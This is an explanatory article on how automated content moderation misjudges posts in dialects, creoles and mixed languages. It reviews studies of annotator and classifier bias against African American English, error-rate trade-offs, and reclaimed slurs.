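# How automated content moderation misjudges harm in dialects, creoles and mixed languages

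## Dialects, creoles and the steps of automated moderation

Automated content moderation is the use of software to find posts that break an online platform's rules and to delete them, hide them or send them to a person for a decision. York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that many platforms adopted it hurriedly early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of this software was trained to recognize harm using text in the standard varieties of a few large languages, especially English. But many people write in dialects or creoles, mix two languages in a sentence, or use nonstandard spellings. The software flags harmless posts and misses harmful ones when it processes such text.

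### Dialects and creoles

In linguistics, a variety is a way of speaking or writing that is characteristic of one group. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) includes regional, social and stylistic differences among those that can distinguish varieties. The standard variety of a language is the form that schools, news media and officials use. A dialect is the variety of a region or social group, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Researchers in language technology use the term more broadly, and the survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) applies it to national varieties too.

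The line between a dialect and a separate language is mostly political. Swedes and Norwegians generally understand each other but are said to speak different "languages", while speakers of different Chinese "dialects" cannot understand one another. Both examples come from the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997). In December 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, had decided to recognise the variety that many of its African American pupils spoke and to take it into account when teaching Standard English. Many people responded that the variety was just lazy or broken English. The society, citing thirty years of research, answered that it was "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The vote on the resolution was unanimous, according to *Suite for Ebony and Phonics*, an article in Discover by a linguist who took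 part.

One of the best-known rules of African American English (AAE) is that "be" marks habitual action. "He be reading" means that he reads regularly, whether or not he is reading now, while "He is reading" means that he is reading at this moment. A University of Massachusetts article describes how Janice Jackson, a doctoral student there, tested children on the difference. She showed them a picture of Cookie Monster ill in bed with no cookies while Elmo stood nearby eating some. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", white children tended to point to Elmo and Black children to Cookie Monster. When she asked who *is* eating cookies, the Black children knew that it was Elmo. At five or six, they already understood a distinction that Standard English does not mark on the verb in this way and that outsiders easily mistake for an error.

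A creole is a full language that grew out of contact between several others. In the usual account, which *On Language Models for Creoles* (2021) follows, adults with no common language first develop a pidgin, a grammatically simplified second language, which becomes a creole when their children grow up with it as their mother tongue. Linguists have argued for decades over whether creoles arise by a special route and whether they are simpler than other languages. In *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) review that dispute and side with research that finds creoles just as complex, including in their word structure. They also trace the low standing of Caribbean creoles to slavery, and note that people long treated these languages as degenerate forms of European ones. *On Language Models for Creoles* puts Nigerian Pidgin, which it counts as a creole despite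 its name, at 100 million speakers and Haitian Creole at 9.6 million.

Creoles are hard for software to process partly because many have no standard spelling, so the same word appears in several forms. Creoles also often share much of their vocabulary with a widely spoken language but have their own grammar, as *JamPatoisNLI* (2022) notes of Jamaican Creole and English. A model trained on English therefore has to process familiar words in constructions that were rare or absent in its training data.

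Linguists disagree about whether Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, is a creole. *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation* (Foo and Ng, 2024) calls it an English-based creole, but other linguists reject the label because English reached Singapore through schools and no pidgin came first. *LionGuard* (2024) explains, word by word, a forum comment that reads "the lao uncles who are drinking there for a few hours liao". *Lao* is Chinese for "old", and *liao* is a particle meaning "already". Such particles convey much of the speaker's attitude. Foo and Ng list both friendliness and hostility among the functions of *lah*. When they trained models to group uses of three particles by function, the models had some success with *meh* and *hor* but none with *lah*. A moderation system faces the same problem when it has to judge whether a remark is hostile.

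### Arabic, mixed languages and Latin letters

Ferguson's *Diglossia* (1959) used that term for communities, including Arabic-speaking ones, where people write and speak formally in a prestigious variety learned at school but talk in another. In many countries some group speaks the standard, or something near it, at home, but in these communities no part of the population uses the high variety for ordinary conversation, and anyone who tries sounds pedantic. Ferguson's Egyptian examples include some very common words: "nose" is *anf* in the high variety and *manakhir* in speech, and a newspaper quoting someone who used the spoken verb for "see", *shaf*, would replace it with the written *ra'a*. The high variety today is Modern Standard Arabic. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) pairs the Levantine greeting *kifak ya Samer?* with the standard *kayfa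 haluk ya Samer?*, both meaning "how are you, Samer?".

Social media has broken down the old division between written and spoken language, since people now write the way they talk. For *Content moderation trends in the MENA region*, Aspen and Singh (2021) interviewed activists and journalists, one of whom said that Twitter had removed a Saudi user's post about a goal in a football match, probably because the word for "goal" in that dialect roughly translates as "missile". The account is second-hand and the explanation is a guess, though a plausible one.

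Code-switching is moving between two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence. *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025) gives a simple example, *Saya dengar food court dia besar* ("I heard their food court is big"), which is Malay with two English words. Speakers can also change language halfway through a clause and change back.

Romanised text is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. Much informal Hindi and Arabic online is romanised, and Arabic writers use digits for sounds that English and French lack: 7 for one kind of *h*, 3 for the consonant *ayn*. There is no standard spelling. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) lists *7abibi*, *7bbi*, *7abebe* and *7bibi* as versions of one word, "my love", and cites an earlier count of 69 spellings of "God willing" in Algerian comments. One spelling can also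 stand for several words, so *matar* is either "airport" or "rain". Some of the 189 Arabic speakers surveyed for the paper thought the practice should die out now that Arabic keyboards are widely available. Others still use it because it is fast and lets them mix languages without changing keyboards, so romanised text and code-switching often occur together.

Language technology has mostly focused on standard varieties. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) assembled tests for 281 varieties because most existing benchmarks covered only standard ones, and it found substantial gaps in performance between standard and non-standard varieties.

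### From written policy to appeal

Suppose an Egyptian woman complains online that a colleague "gave her a bomb", an idiom that Aspen and Singh record as meaning to mess something up for someone. The platform already has a policy that forbids threats of violence, among other things. It has collected posts and paid annotators to label each one as harmful or harmless under that policy. Engineers have then trained a model on these examples to match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. If the annotators did not know the idiom and marked it as a threat, the model learns to label it as one.

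The system gives her complaint a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the post if the platform has set the threshold at 0.8, but not if the threshold is 0.9. The platform also chooses what happens to a flagged post: it may delete the post, show it to fewer people, suspend the account, or queue the post for human review. Platforms commonly set two thresholds, removing posts that score above the higher one automatically and sending those that fall between the two to a human reviewer. That reviewer may not read Egyptian Arabic, and platforms have been shifting this stage from people to AI too.

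The last step is the appeal, in which the user asks the platform to look again. Aspen and Singh's interviewees said that appeals were not always available in Arabic, and that they took longer because fewer staff were proficient in the language. The rules were sometimes missing in Arabic or so badly translated that users could not tell what they had done wrong. An appeal against removal also helps only when a post has been wrongly removed. The woman in the bomb example knows that her post is gone, but she gets no notice when a real threat against her scores 0.4 and stays up. She has to find it and report it herself.

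### Four kinds of system

The simplest system is a keyword list, which flags any post containing a word on it. It needs no training and often produces no score, but it catches only the spellings its makers anticipated. HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than fifty languages, was built by semi-automatically translating an Italian list. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran HurtLex on Hindi test sentences written in Latin letters for *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, and it flagged none of them, whether hateful or harmless.

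A toxicity classifier is a model that scores each text for how abusive or offensive it is. It can interpret a word using the words around it, so it may learn that a swear word added to "that's a great idea" is only emphasis, if its training examples included enough harmless swearing. A guard model is a language model trained further specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Many guard models are built to screen what people ask chatbots, under a broad safety policy, but platforms can also use them on posts. Developers report that Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and PolyGuard covers 17.

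The remaining option is to use a general language model as a judge. The operator puts the policy and the post into a prompt and asks for a verdict, perhaps with reasons. The operator can then change the rules by editing the prompt, without relabelling posts and retraining a model. But how the model interprets "gave me a bomb" still depends on the Arabic in its training data, and the operator still needs labelled posts in the dialect to measure how often the verdicts are wrong.

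Sabadin and colleagues compared systems of the first three kinds on test cases in eleven languages. The harmless cases were designed to resemble hate on the surface, for instance by quoting an insult to condemn it. The harmful ones were implicit hate, with no slur, profanity or open insult. In English, the keyword list flagged 52.7% of the harmless cases and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. A toxicity classifier flagged 51.8% and missed 42.1%. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models did much better, flagging 26.2% and missing 8.6%. PolyGuard missed only 0.7% of the hateful cases but flagged 60.7% of the harmless ones. Error rates should be far lower on ordinary posts, most of which look nothing like hate, and the guard models' developers had not built them for this task.

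### Two error rates

Those pairs of figures are instances of the two rates on which everything later depends. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that a system wrongly flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful posts that it fails to flag. Here are invented counts for 1,000 posts in a standard variety and 1,000 in a dialect:

| | Harmless posts | Of these, flagged | False-positive rate | Harmful posts | Of these, not flagged | Miss rate |
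|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 900 | 45 | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Dialect | 900 | 135 | 15% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Each rate has its own denominator, so neither can be calculated from the other. In this example, dialect speakers have three times as many harmless posts removed as other speakers and see twice as much abuse stay up. Raising the threshold would spare some of the 135 harmless posts but let through more than the current 40 harmful ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Both numbers will fall only if the system gets better at telling harmful posts in the dialect from harmless ones.

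A moderation system that relies on surface features can easily be both too strict and too lenient with the same people. Harmless dialect posts contain words and grammar that resemble the system's examples of abuse, and abuse in the dialect takes forms that those examples never included. A Syrian journalist described something similar to Aspen and Singh, saying that Facebook had repeatedly deleted or deactivated the journalist's account and those of other opponents of the Assad government, but had left up graphic images posted by regime-affiliated journalists even after the journalist reported them.

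Few studies measure over-flagging and missed harm together. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic cases, its highest figure for any language. It also missed 15.9% of the implicit hate in Arabic, almost three times its rate in any other language except romanised Hindi. Native speakers had little trouble with the same cases. The evidence that Arabic fares worse is stronger for missed hate than for over-flagging, because PolyGuard over-flagged in every language and the differences between languages were no larger than chance would produce. Two of the three researchers founded a company that builds detection systems of the kind they recommend, and the third advises it. Other studies tend to cover only one of the two failures, with evidence of over-flagging coming mostly from English dialects and evidence of missed harm mostly from languages with little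 data. The conclusion that both failures affect the same language varieties is therefore largely an inference for now.

A shortage of data must explain much of this for many creoles and smaller languages, but it explains the errors with AAE less well. AAE is a variety of English, which has more training text and more labelled examples of abuse than any other language, yet classifiers have labelled it offensive up to twice as often as other English. AAE may be scarce even in English data, which are mainly *standard* English, but scarcity alone should produce errors in no particular direction, and these lean heavily towards finding offence. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the trouble lies partly in what classifiers learn from the data. If so, more examples of the same kind could leave the error in place or even entrench it.

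## How labels and training turn a dialect into a sign of harm

The tendency to find offence in AAE starts with the choice of posts to label. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, put abuse at no more than 3% of tweets, so annotators labelling a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. Researchers building a dataset therefore look for abuse, usually by searching for offensive words.

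Two datasets of English tweets recur in this research. Thomas Davidson and colleagues built the first in 2017 by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate-speech vocabulary. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues built the second in 2018 from a random sample, to which they added tweets that had a negative tone and contained Hatebase terms. Searches like these also return a lot of ordinary conversation. In a later audit, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain that the 2017 dataset contains too much African American English (AAE) because some Hatebase terms common among AAE speakers appeared on Twitter more often than the other terms. AAE can therefore be common among a model's examples of abuse even when it is rare in the training text as a whole.

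Crowdworkers then labelled the tweets. For Davidson's dataset, they chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and neither, and the majority chose "offensive" for 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets. For Founta's, they chose between "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "normal". Nearly half of Founta's workers (48%) were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether they understood English well enough for the task. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday", which someone who learned English at school may well not know.

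### Guessing the dialect of a tweet

To check such labels for dialect bias, researchers need to know which tweets are in AAE, which Twitter does not record. Most studies have relied on a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that included coordinates and matched each to its census area, which typically had 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged the demographics of these areas over all of a user's tweets to get a rough profile of the user's surroundings, such as 60% Black, 25% white, 10% Hispanic and 5% Asian.

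They then fitted a model with four vocabularies, one for each group. It assumes that a tweet mixes the four in proportions close to the author's neighbourhood profile, though any single tweet may depart from it. The fitting procedure assigns every word to one vocabulary and revises the assignments over and over. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the chance of assigning a word to vocabulary *k* is proportional to:

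(frequency of the word in vocabulary *k*) × (number of other words in the tweet now assigned to *k* + 10 × share of group *k* in the neighbourhood)

The neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words of text. The author with the invented profile starts with 6 points for the Black-aligned vocabulary and 2.5 for the white-aligned one, but a tweet full of words typical of white neighbourhoods can outweigh that initial difference. Later studies usually count a tweet or a user as AAE when the model's estimate is above 80%.

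Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists know of the dialect. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the other three. *Talmbout* ("talking about") was about 810 times as probable. The exception was *brotha*, which is now widely used. Habitual "be" before a verb, as in "I be tripping", was almost 12 times as common in tweets by the most strongly Black-aligned users as in those by white-aligned users. The model therefore does find AAE, but the words it ties most closely to Black neighbourhoods also include disguised swear words such as *axx* and *bxtch*, so a tweet can count as AAE partly because its author swears. Many African Americans also do not write in AAE, and some people who do are not African American.

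### What annotators marked as offensive

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) applied this model to both datasets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. The more likely a tweet was to be in AAE, the more often annotators had labeled it "offensive" in Davidson's dataset (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) or "abusive" in Founta's (0.355). The correlation was weak for the most serious labels, at 0.141 for "hateful" in Founta's dataset and −0.057 for "hate speech" in Davidson's. Annotators seem to have interpreted AAE as rude much more than as hateful.

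A correlation cannot prove the labels wrong, since the AAE tweets might really have been ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore had new annotators label 1,351 tweets from the two datasets under three conditions, with five annotators per tweet in each. One group saw only the text, another saw the text and the tweet's probable dialect, and the third saw the text and the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, annotators answered "yes" 42.5% of the time if they saw only the text, 33.1% if they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% if they also saw the race. Counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average was 0.55 for the text-only group and 0.44 for each of the others. On whether the tweet offended the annotators personally, only the information about race made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

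The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so what annotators knew about the speaker changed the labels. But besides naming the dialect, the instructions told annotators that certain words, and the suffix "-ass", count as harmless in AAE, so some may simply have followed that guidance. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. About three quarters of the annotators were white. The experiment also had no independent standard for deciding which set of labels was right, and it did not include training a classifier on the new labels.

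Naming a tweet's dialect may reduce bias in human raters but not in language models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had language models rate tweets in African American English (AAE) and in standard English for traits such as politeness and aggression. The ratings were more biased against AAE when the prompt named the dialect than when the models were given only the text.

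Another possible explanation for the labels is prejudice. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then questioned them about their beliefs. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five contained swearing, and five were in AAE without swearing, such as one that begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the racist posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.574) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.089). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes with the beliefs, about 33% for the racist posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. None of the beliefs or identities studied predicted how *offensive* people found the AAE posts. To the researchers' surprise, Black and white annotators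 did not differ detectably either.

They repeated the exercise with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. This time the AAE posts could contain swearing, and conservatives did rate them as more offensive and more racist. Again, the associations were mostly small. The largest was for racism ratings of posts with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed.

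On this evidence, screening out prejudiced annotators would do more to help a platform catch racism than to stop it from flagging AAE. Hiring Black annotators would not be enough by itself either, though the study's Black annotators were not asked whether they spoke AAE. Much of the problem may be that annotators of all kinds judge short texts by the rules of standard English, without knowing who wrote them or seeing the conversation they came from.

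### From labels to classifiers

A classifier learns to match its annotators' labels, so it will treat a spelling that occurs mostly in tweets marked "offensive" as evidence of offence, whether or not the spelling offended anyone. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, learned from labels that crowdworkers gave to text alone. In a 2019 example from Sap and colleagues, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

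They also trained neural classifiers on the two datasets and tested them on tweets held back from training. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% for white-aligned tweets. The one trained on Founta's data wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. These rates are measured against the annotators' labels. If annotators marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier that did the same was counted as correct, so the true rate of false alarms is probably higher.

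A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this problem. On Davidson's data, the classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, even though it got 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets wrong. Its accuracy on AAE was high because so few of the AAE tweets had any label other than "offensive". Total errors came to 5.7%, so non-offensive tweets can have made up at most about 12% of the AAE test set (5.7 divided by 46.3). A classifier that labels nearly every AAE tweet offensive will score well on such a test.

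The same pattern appeared on other tweets. On the large collection that Blodgett and colleagues gathered, the classifier trained on Davidson's data gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on Founta's data gave AAE tweets an average 24.6% probability of being "abusive", compared with 11.4% for white-aligned tweets.

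Davidson and colleagues reached much the same result in the same year with a simpler kind of classifier and three more datasets. Waseem and Hovy had collected tweets containing terms they considered hateful and labelled them for racism and sexism. Waseem later had feminist and anti-racist activists relabel some of these tweets and label others. Golbeck and colleagues had labelled tweets as harassment or not. Davidson's team trained one classifier on each of the five datasets and ran all five classifiers on tweets by two groups of users from Blodgett's collection, one whose language was at least 80% Black-aligned and one whose language was at least 80% white-aligned. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share that received each label.

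| Training dataset | Label | Share of Black-aligned tweets | Share of white-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
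| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Racism in the first dataset was the only label applied more often to white-aligned tweets, and the classifier hardly ever used it because most of the racist examples in that dataset were anti-Muslim. Activists' labels did no better than crowdworkers'. The classifier trained on them labeled Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. Founta's dataset also had a spam label, which its classifier gave to Black-aligned tweets 1.9 times as often, a difference that rudeness does not easily explain. However, these ratios do not compare false-positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive.

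### The toxic-bert test

The classifiers tested in 2019 were research models, but Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier that anyone can download. Its developers trained it on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw. Ghimire took 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets from Blodgett's collection, using only those for which the dialect model's estimate was above 80%, and removed links and user names. The AAE tweets scored an average of 0.279 for toxicity, and the standard English tweets 0.148. For "identity hate" (hatred of a group), the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. Ghimire gives the ratios as 1.8 and 8.8, which differ slightly from those calculated from the averages.

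The second ratio is more striking but less important, because both identity-hate averages are close to zero and the classifier still rated most AAE tweets as very unlikely to be hateful. The toxicity gap matters more in practice, since platforms act on scores of that kind. At every threshold except the two extremes, toxic-bert flagged more of the AAE tweets. Ghimire presents this as a difference in false-positive rates, but the calculation treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, and no one had read them to check. The dialect labels were also a model's guesses. Because toxic-bert is an older model whose developers now recommend a successor, the result is weak evidence about newer systems. It does confirm that the pattern found in 2019 is not limited to classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets.

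### How a small shift in scores multiplies errors

A modest difference in average scores can produce a large difference in errors. Many classifiers compute a raw score, which can be any number, and then convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, where a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5. Suppose a platform flags every post with a raw score above 0. Suppose also that harmless posts average −2 in the standard variety and −1 in the dialect, and that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The platform would then wrongly flag about 2.3% of harmless posts in the standard variety and 15.9% in the dialect.

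For the standard variety, the threshold is then two standard deviations above the average, and 2.3% of a normal distribution lies above it. For the dialect, the threshold is only one standard deviation above the average, and 15.9% lies above it. The one-point shift therefore makes false positives about seven times as common.

Now suppose that training has shifted harmful posts by the same amount, so that they average 1 in the standard variety and 2 in the dialect. The table gives both error rates at two thresholds:

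| | Standard variety | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, threshold 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Miss rate, threshold 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| False-positive rate, threshold 1 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Miss rate, threshold 1 | 50.0% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the dialect's false-positive rate to what the standard variety had before. But half of the harmful posts in the standard variety now stay up. The ratio between the two false-positive rates also grows from 7 to about 17, because the bell curve thins out so quickly at its far end. So a platform can remove fewer harmless dialect posts than before and still treat dialect speakers more unequally.

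In this example, dialect speakers face more false alarms and fewer misses, whereas both errors were higher for them in the earlier example with invented counts. Sap and colleagues' 2019 classifiers also behaved like a shifted scale. The one trained on Davidson's data missed only 1.1% of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 7.9% of the white-aligned ones. The evidence from these classifiers therefore shows only over-flagging of AAE, though they may also miss abuse that the annotators failed to recognise.

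### Do the tweets differ in more than dialect?

The main objection to these comparisons is that AAE tweets and white-aligned tweets may differ in content as well as dialect. If more of the AAE tweets in a sample are abusive, a perfect classifier would flag more of them. Sap and colleagues state that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they say that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms. The dialect model also identifies AAE by its words, some of which are swear words, so it may select tweets that a toxicity classifier is bound to score highly.

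In 2019, Sap and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on the dialect model. They applied their classifiers to 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, 374 African American and 3,184 white. The classifier trained on Davidson's data gave tweets by African American users an average probability of 20.0% of being "offensive", compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. The ratio was 1.5, down from 2.1 when tweets were grouped by guessed dialect. The dialect model may have exaggerated the gap, or the gap may have shrunk because African Americans write many of their tweets in standard English. A sizeable difference remains without any guessing, though the two groups may have tweeted about different things.

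Other studies have tried to hold the vocabulary constant. In the study by Davidson and colleagues, the n-word in its "-a" spelling appears in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, so that word alone could produce part of the gap. When they compared only tweets containing it, most of the differences shrank and a few reversed. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled a smaller share of Black-aligned than white-aligned tweets as hate speech (57.8% against 64.5%), but a larger share as merely offensive (41.8% against 34.7%). Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled Black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, a wider gap than in tweets generally. These comparisons are only a partial control, because the other words in the tweets can still differ.

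Sap and colleagues left out all tweets containing a given word, measured the correlations between AAE and the labels again, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the "hateful" label in Founta's data, where the correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they left out tweets containing the "-a" forms of the n-word. So no single word explains why annotators found AAE abusive, but a group of words still might.

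In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) used software to sort the words in 75,023 tweets from Founta's dataset into topics, based on which words occur together. Most of the 30 topics had little to do with either AAE or abuse, but one, made up largely of curse words, was strongly associated with both. In tweets that annotators had labelled abusive and that were about 80% likely to be AAE, this topic made up more than half of the expected content. Yet typical examples of it include a complaint about having to be in "dusty" Mississippi, which attacks nobody. A second topic, with different curse words, contained more personal insults and pornography, but it was less common in abusive tweets the more likely they were to be AAE. Davidson and Bhattacharya warn that the dialect model may rely on the same cues as the annotators,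 which would inflate the association.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of swearing most directly in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained newer classifiers on Davidson's and Founta's datasets and collected about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words. Then they replaced each swear word with a milder one of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". The share of tweets that the Davidson classifier labelled "offensive" fell from 96% to 64%. With the Founta classifier, the share labelled "abusive" fell from 68% to 51% and the share labelled "hateful" from 28% to 5%. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They broadly confirmed the effect but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

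Swear words clearly matter a great deal, but the classifier still found 64% of tweets offensive after they were reworded to remove them, more than twice the 28% it found offensive among AAE tweets generally. Faulty editing accounts for some of the 64%, since in a check of 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Harris and colleagues also found that tweets with constructions such as habitual "be" or "ain't" received about the same labels as other AAE tweets. Grammar may still have an effect, because they compared these tweets only with other AAE tweets and not with the same sentences in standard English.

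Whether to control for swearing at all is also debatable. If AAE speakers use "ass" for emphasis and nobody takes offence, a classifier that flags them for it is making the mistake under investigation, and removing the word from the comparison hides part of that mistake. A fair comparison has to hold constant how much harm the posts do. That would need a large set of real posts that AAE speakers had judged for harm, and Harris and colleagues named the lack of such a dataset as a gap in the field.

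Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, came closer by statistical means. They counted the expressions from an AAE dictionary in tweets, YouTube film reviews and transcripts of spoken interviews, and estimated how well this count predicted toxicity scores after controlling for parts of speech and types of word. They also compared utterances with similar meanings. In most settings, texts with more AAE expressions still received higher toxicity scores, and the link was stronger online than in the interviews. Their tests included Detoxify, the successor to toxic-bert that Ghimire left for future work, and even the version its developers call "unbiased" was affected. That version scored "I can't forget you" at 0.02 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.53. This is only one pair, but the two sentences mean the same thing and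 neither contains swearing.

The tightest control uses such pairs throughout. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and AAE, with identical content, and asked 19 language models 50 times whether each was toxic. The study didn't need a model to guess which messages were in AAE, and differences in subject couldn't affect the results. Eighteen of the 19 models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Something in the dialect itself therefore raises the scores, at least in these models. But 20 invented messages are a small sample, and sentences built from a list of AAE features may not resemble what speakers post. We also can't use the 9-point gap to work out how much of the twofold gaps of 2019 was due to dialect, since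 those came from different systems and from real tweets.

Törnberg tested the models as annotators, a job that developers and researchers increasingly give them instead of crowdworkers. They usually check a model by comparing a small sample of its labels with human ones. Törnberg thinks this check is unlikely to expose the bias, and it will be even less likely to do so if the human labels have the same bias.

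## Slurs, insults and jokes whose meaning depends on who speaks and where

Törnberg could compare AAE with standard English because each pair of messages had the same content. With slurs and insults, even identical wording can be an attack or a sign of affection. Which it is depends on who writes it, who reads it, where they live and what the word means there, but many moderation systems receive only the text.

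### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that targets them, using it among themselves without hostility. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) adopts the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" largely has. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable as a general name for the group, as with the n-word. A classifier can learn from text that "queer" is often harmless, because the word now appears in many ordinary sentences. The n-word is harder to classify, because the same post may be friendly from a Black author and abusive from a white one.

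Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, published 3,728 short English test cases of 29 types. In 81 of them a speaker uses a reclaimed slur, for example to boast of being the "freshest" in the room. The researchers tested two classifiers that they had trained on Davidson's and Founta's datasets, and two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the share of reclaimed-slur cases that each correctly left alone:

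| Reclaimed word (number of cases) | Trained on Davidson's data | Trained on Founta's data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word, "-a" spelling (19) | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anti-gay slur, short and long forms (32) | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "Queer" (15) | 0% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 0% |
| "Bitch" (15) | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| All (81) | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

Most of the figures for single words are close to 0% or 100%, which suggests that the systems' decisions depended mainly on the word, not the rest of the sentence. SiftNinja is the clearest example. It missed 91% of all the hateful cases in HateCheck, yet it flagged every reclaimed slur except "bitch". None of the four systems flagged hateful uses of slurs more often than reclaimed ones. Perspective, for instance, flagged 66.0% of the hateful uses and 71.6% of the reclaimed ones. The comparison is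 rough because the two sets contain different slurs, but it gives no sign that any system could distinguish hateful uses from reclaimed ones.

Newer models do much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on HateCheck in September 2026. Each scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed. Many of the remaining errors involve reclaimed slurs. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless cases about Black people, 8 of which used reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has only 19 cases with the n-word, so the model got about two in five of them wrong.

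Real posts are probably harder to judge than HateCheck's test cases. HateCheck includes only cases on which at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, and its sentences have been public for years, so they may be in newer models' training data. It covers only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the test to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents of the English cases.

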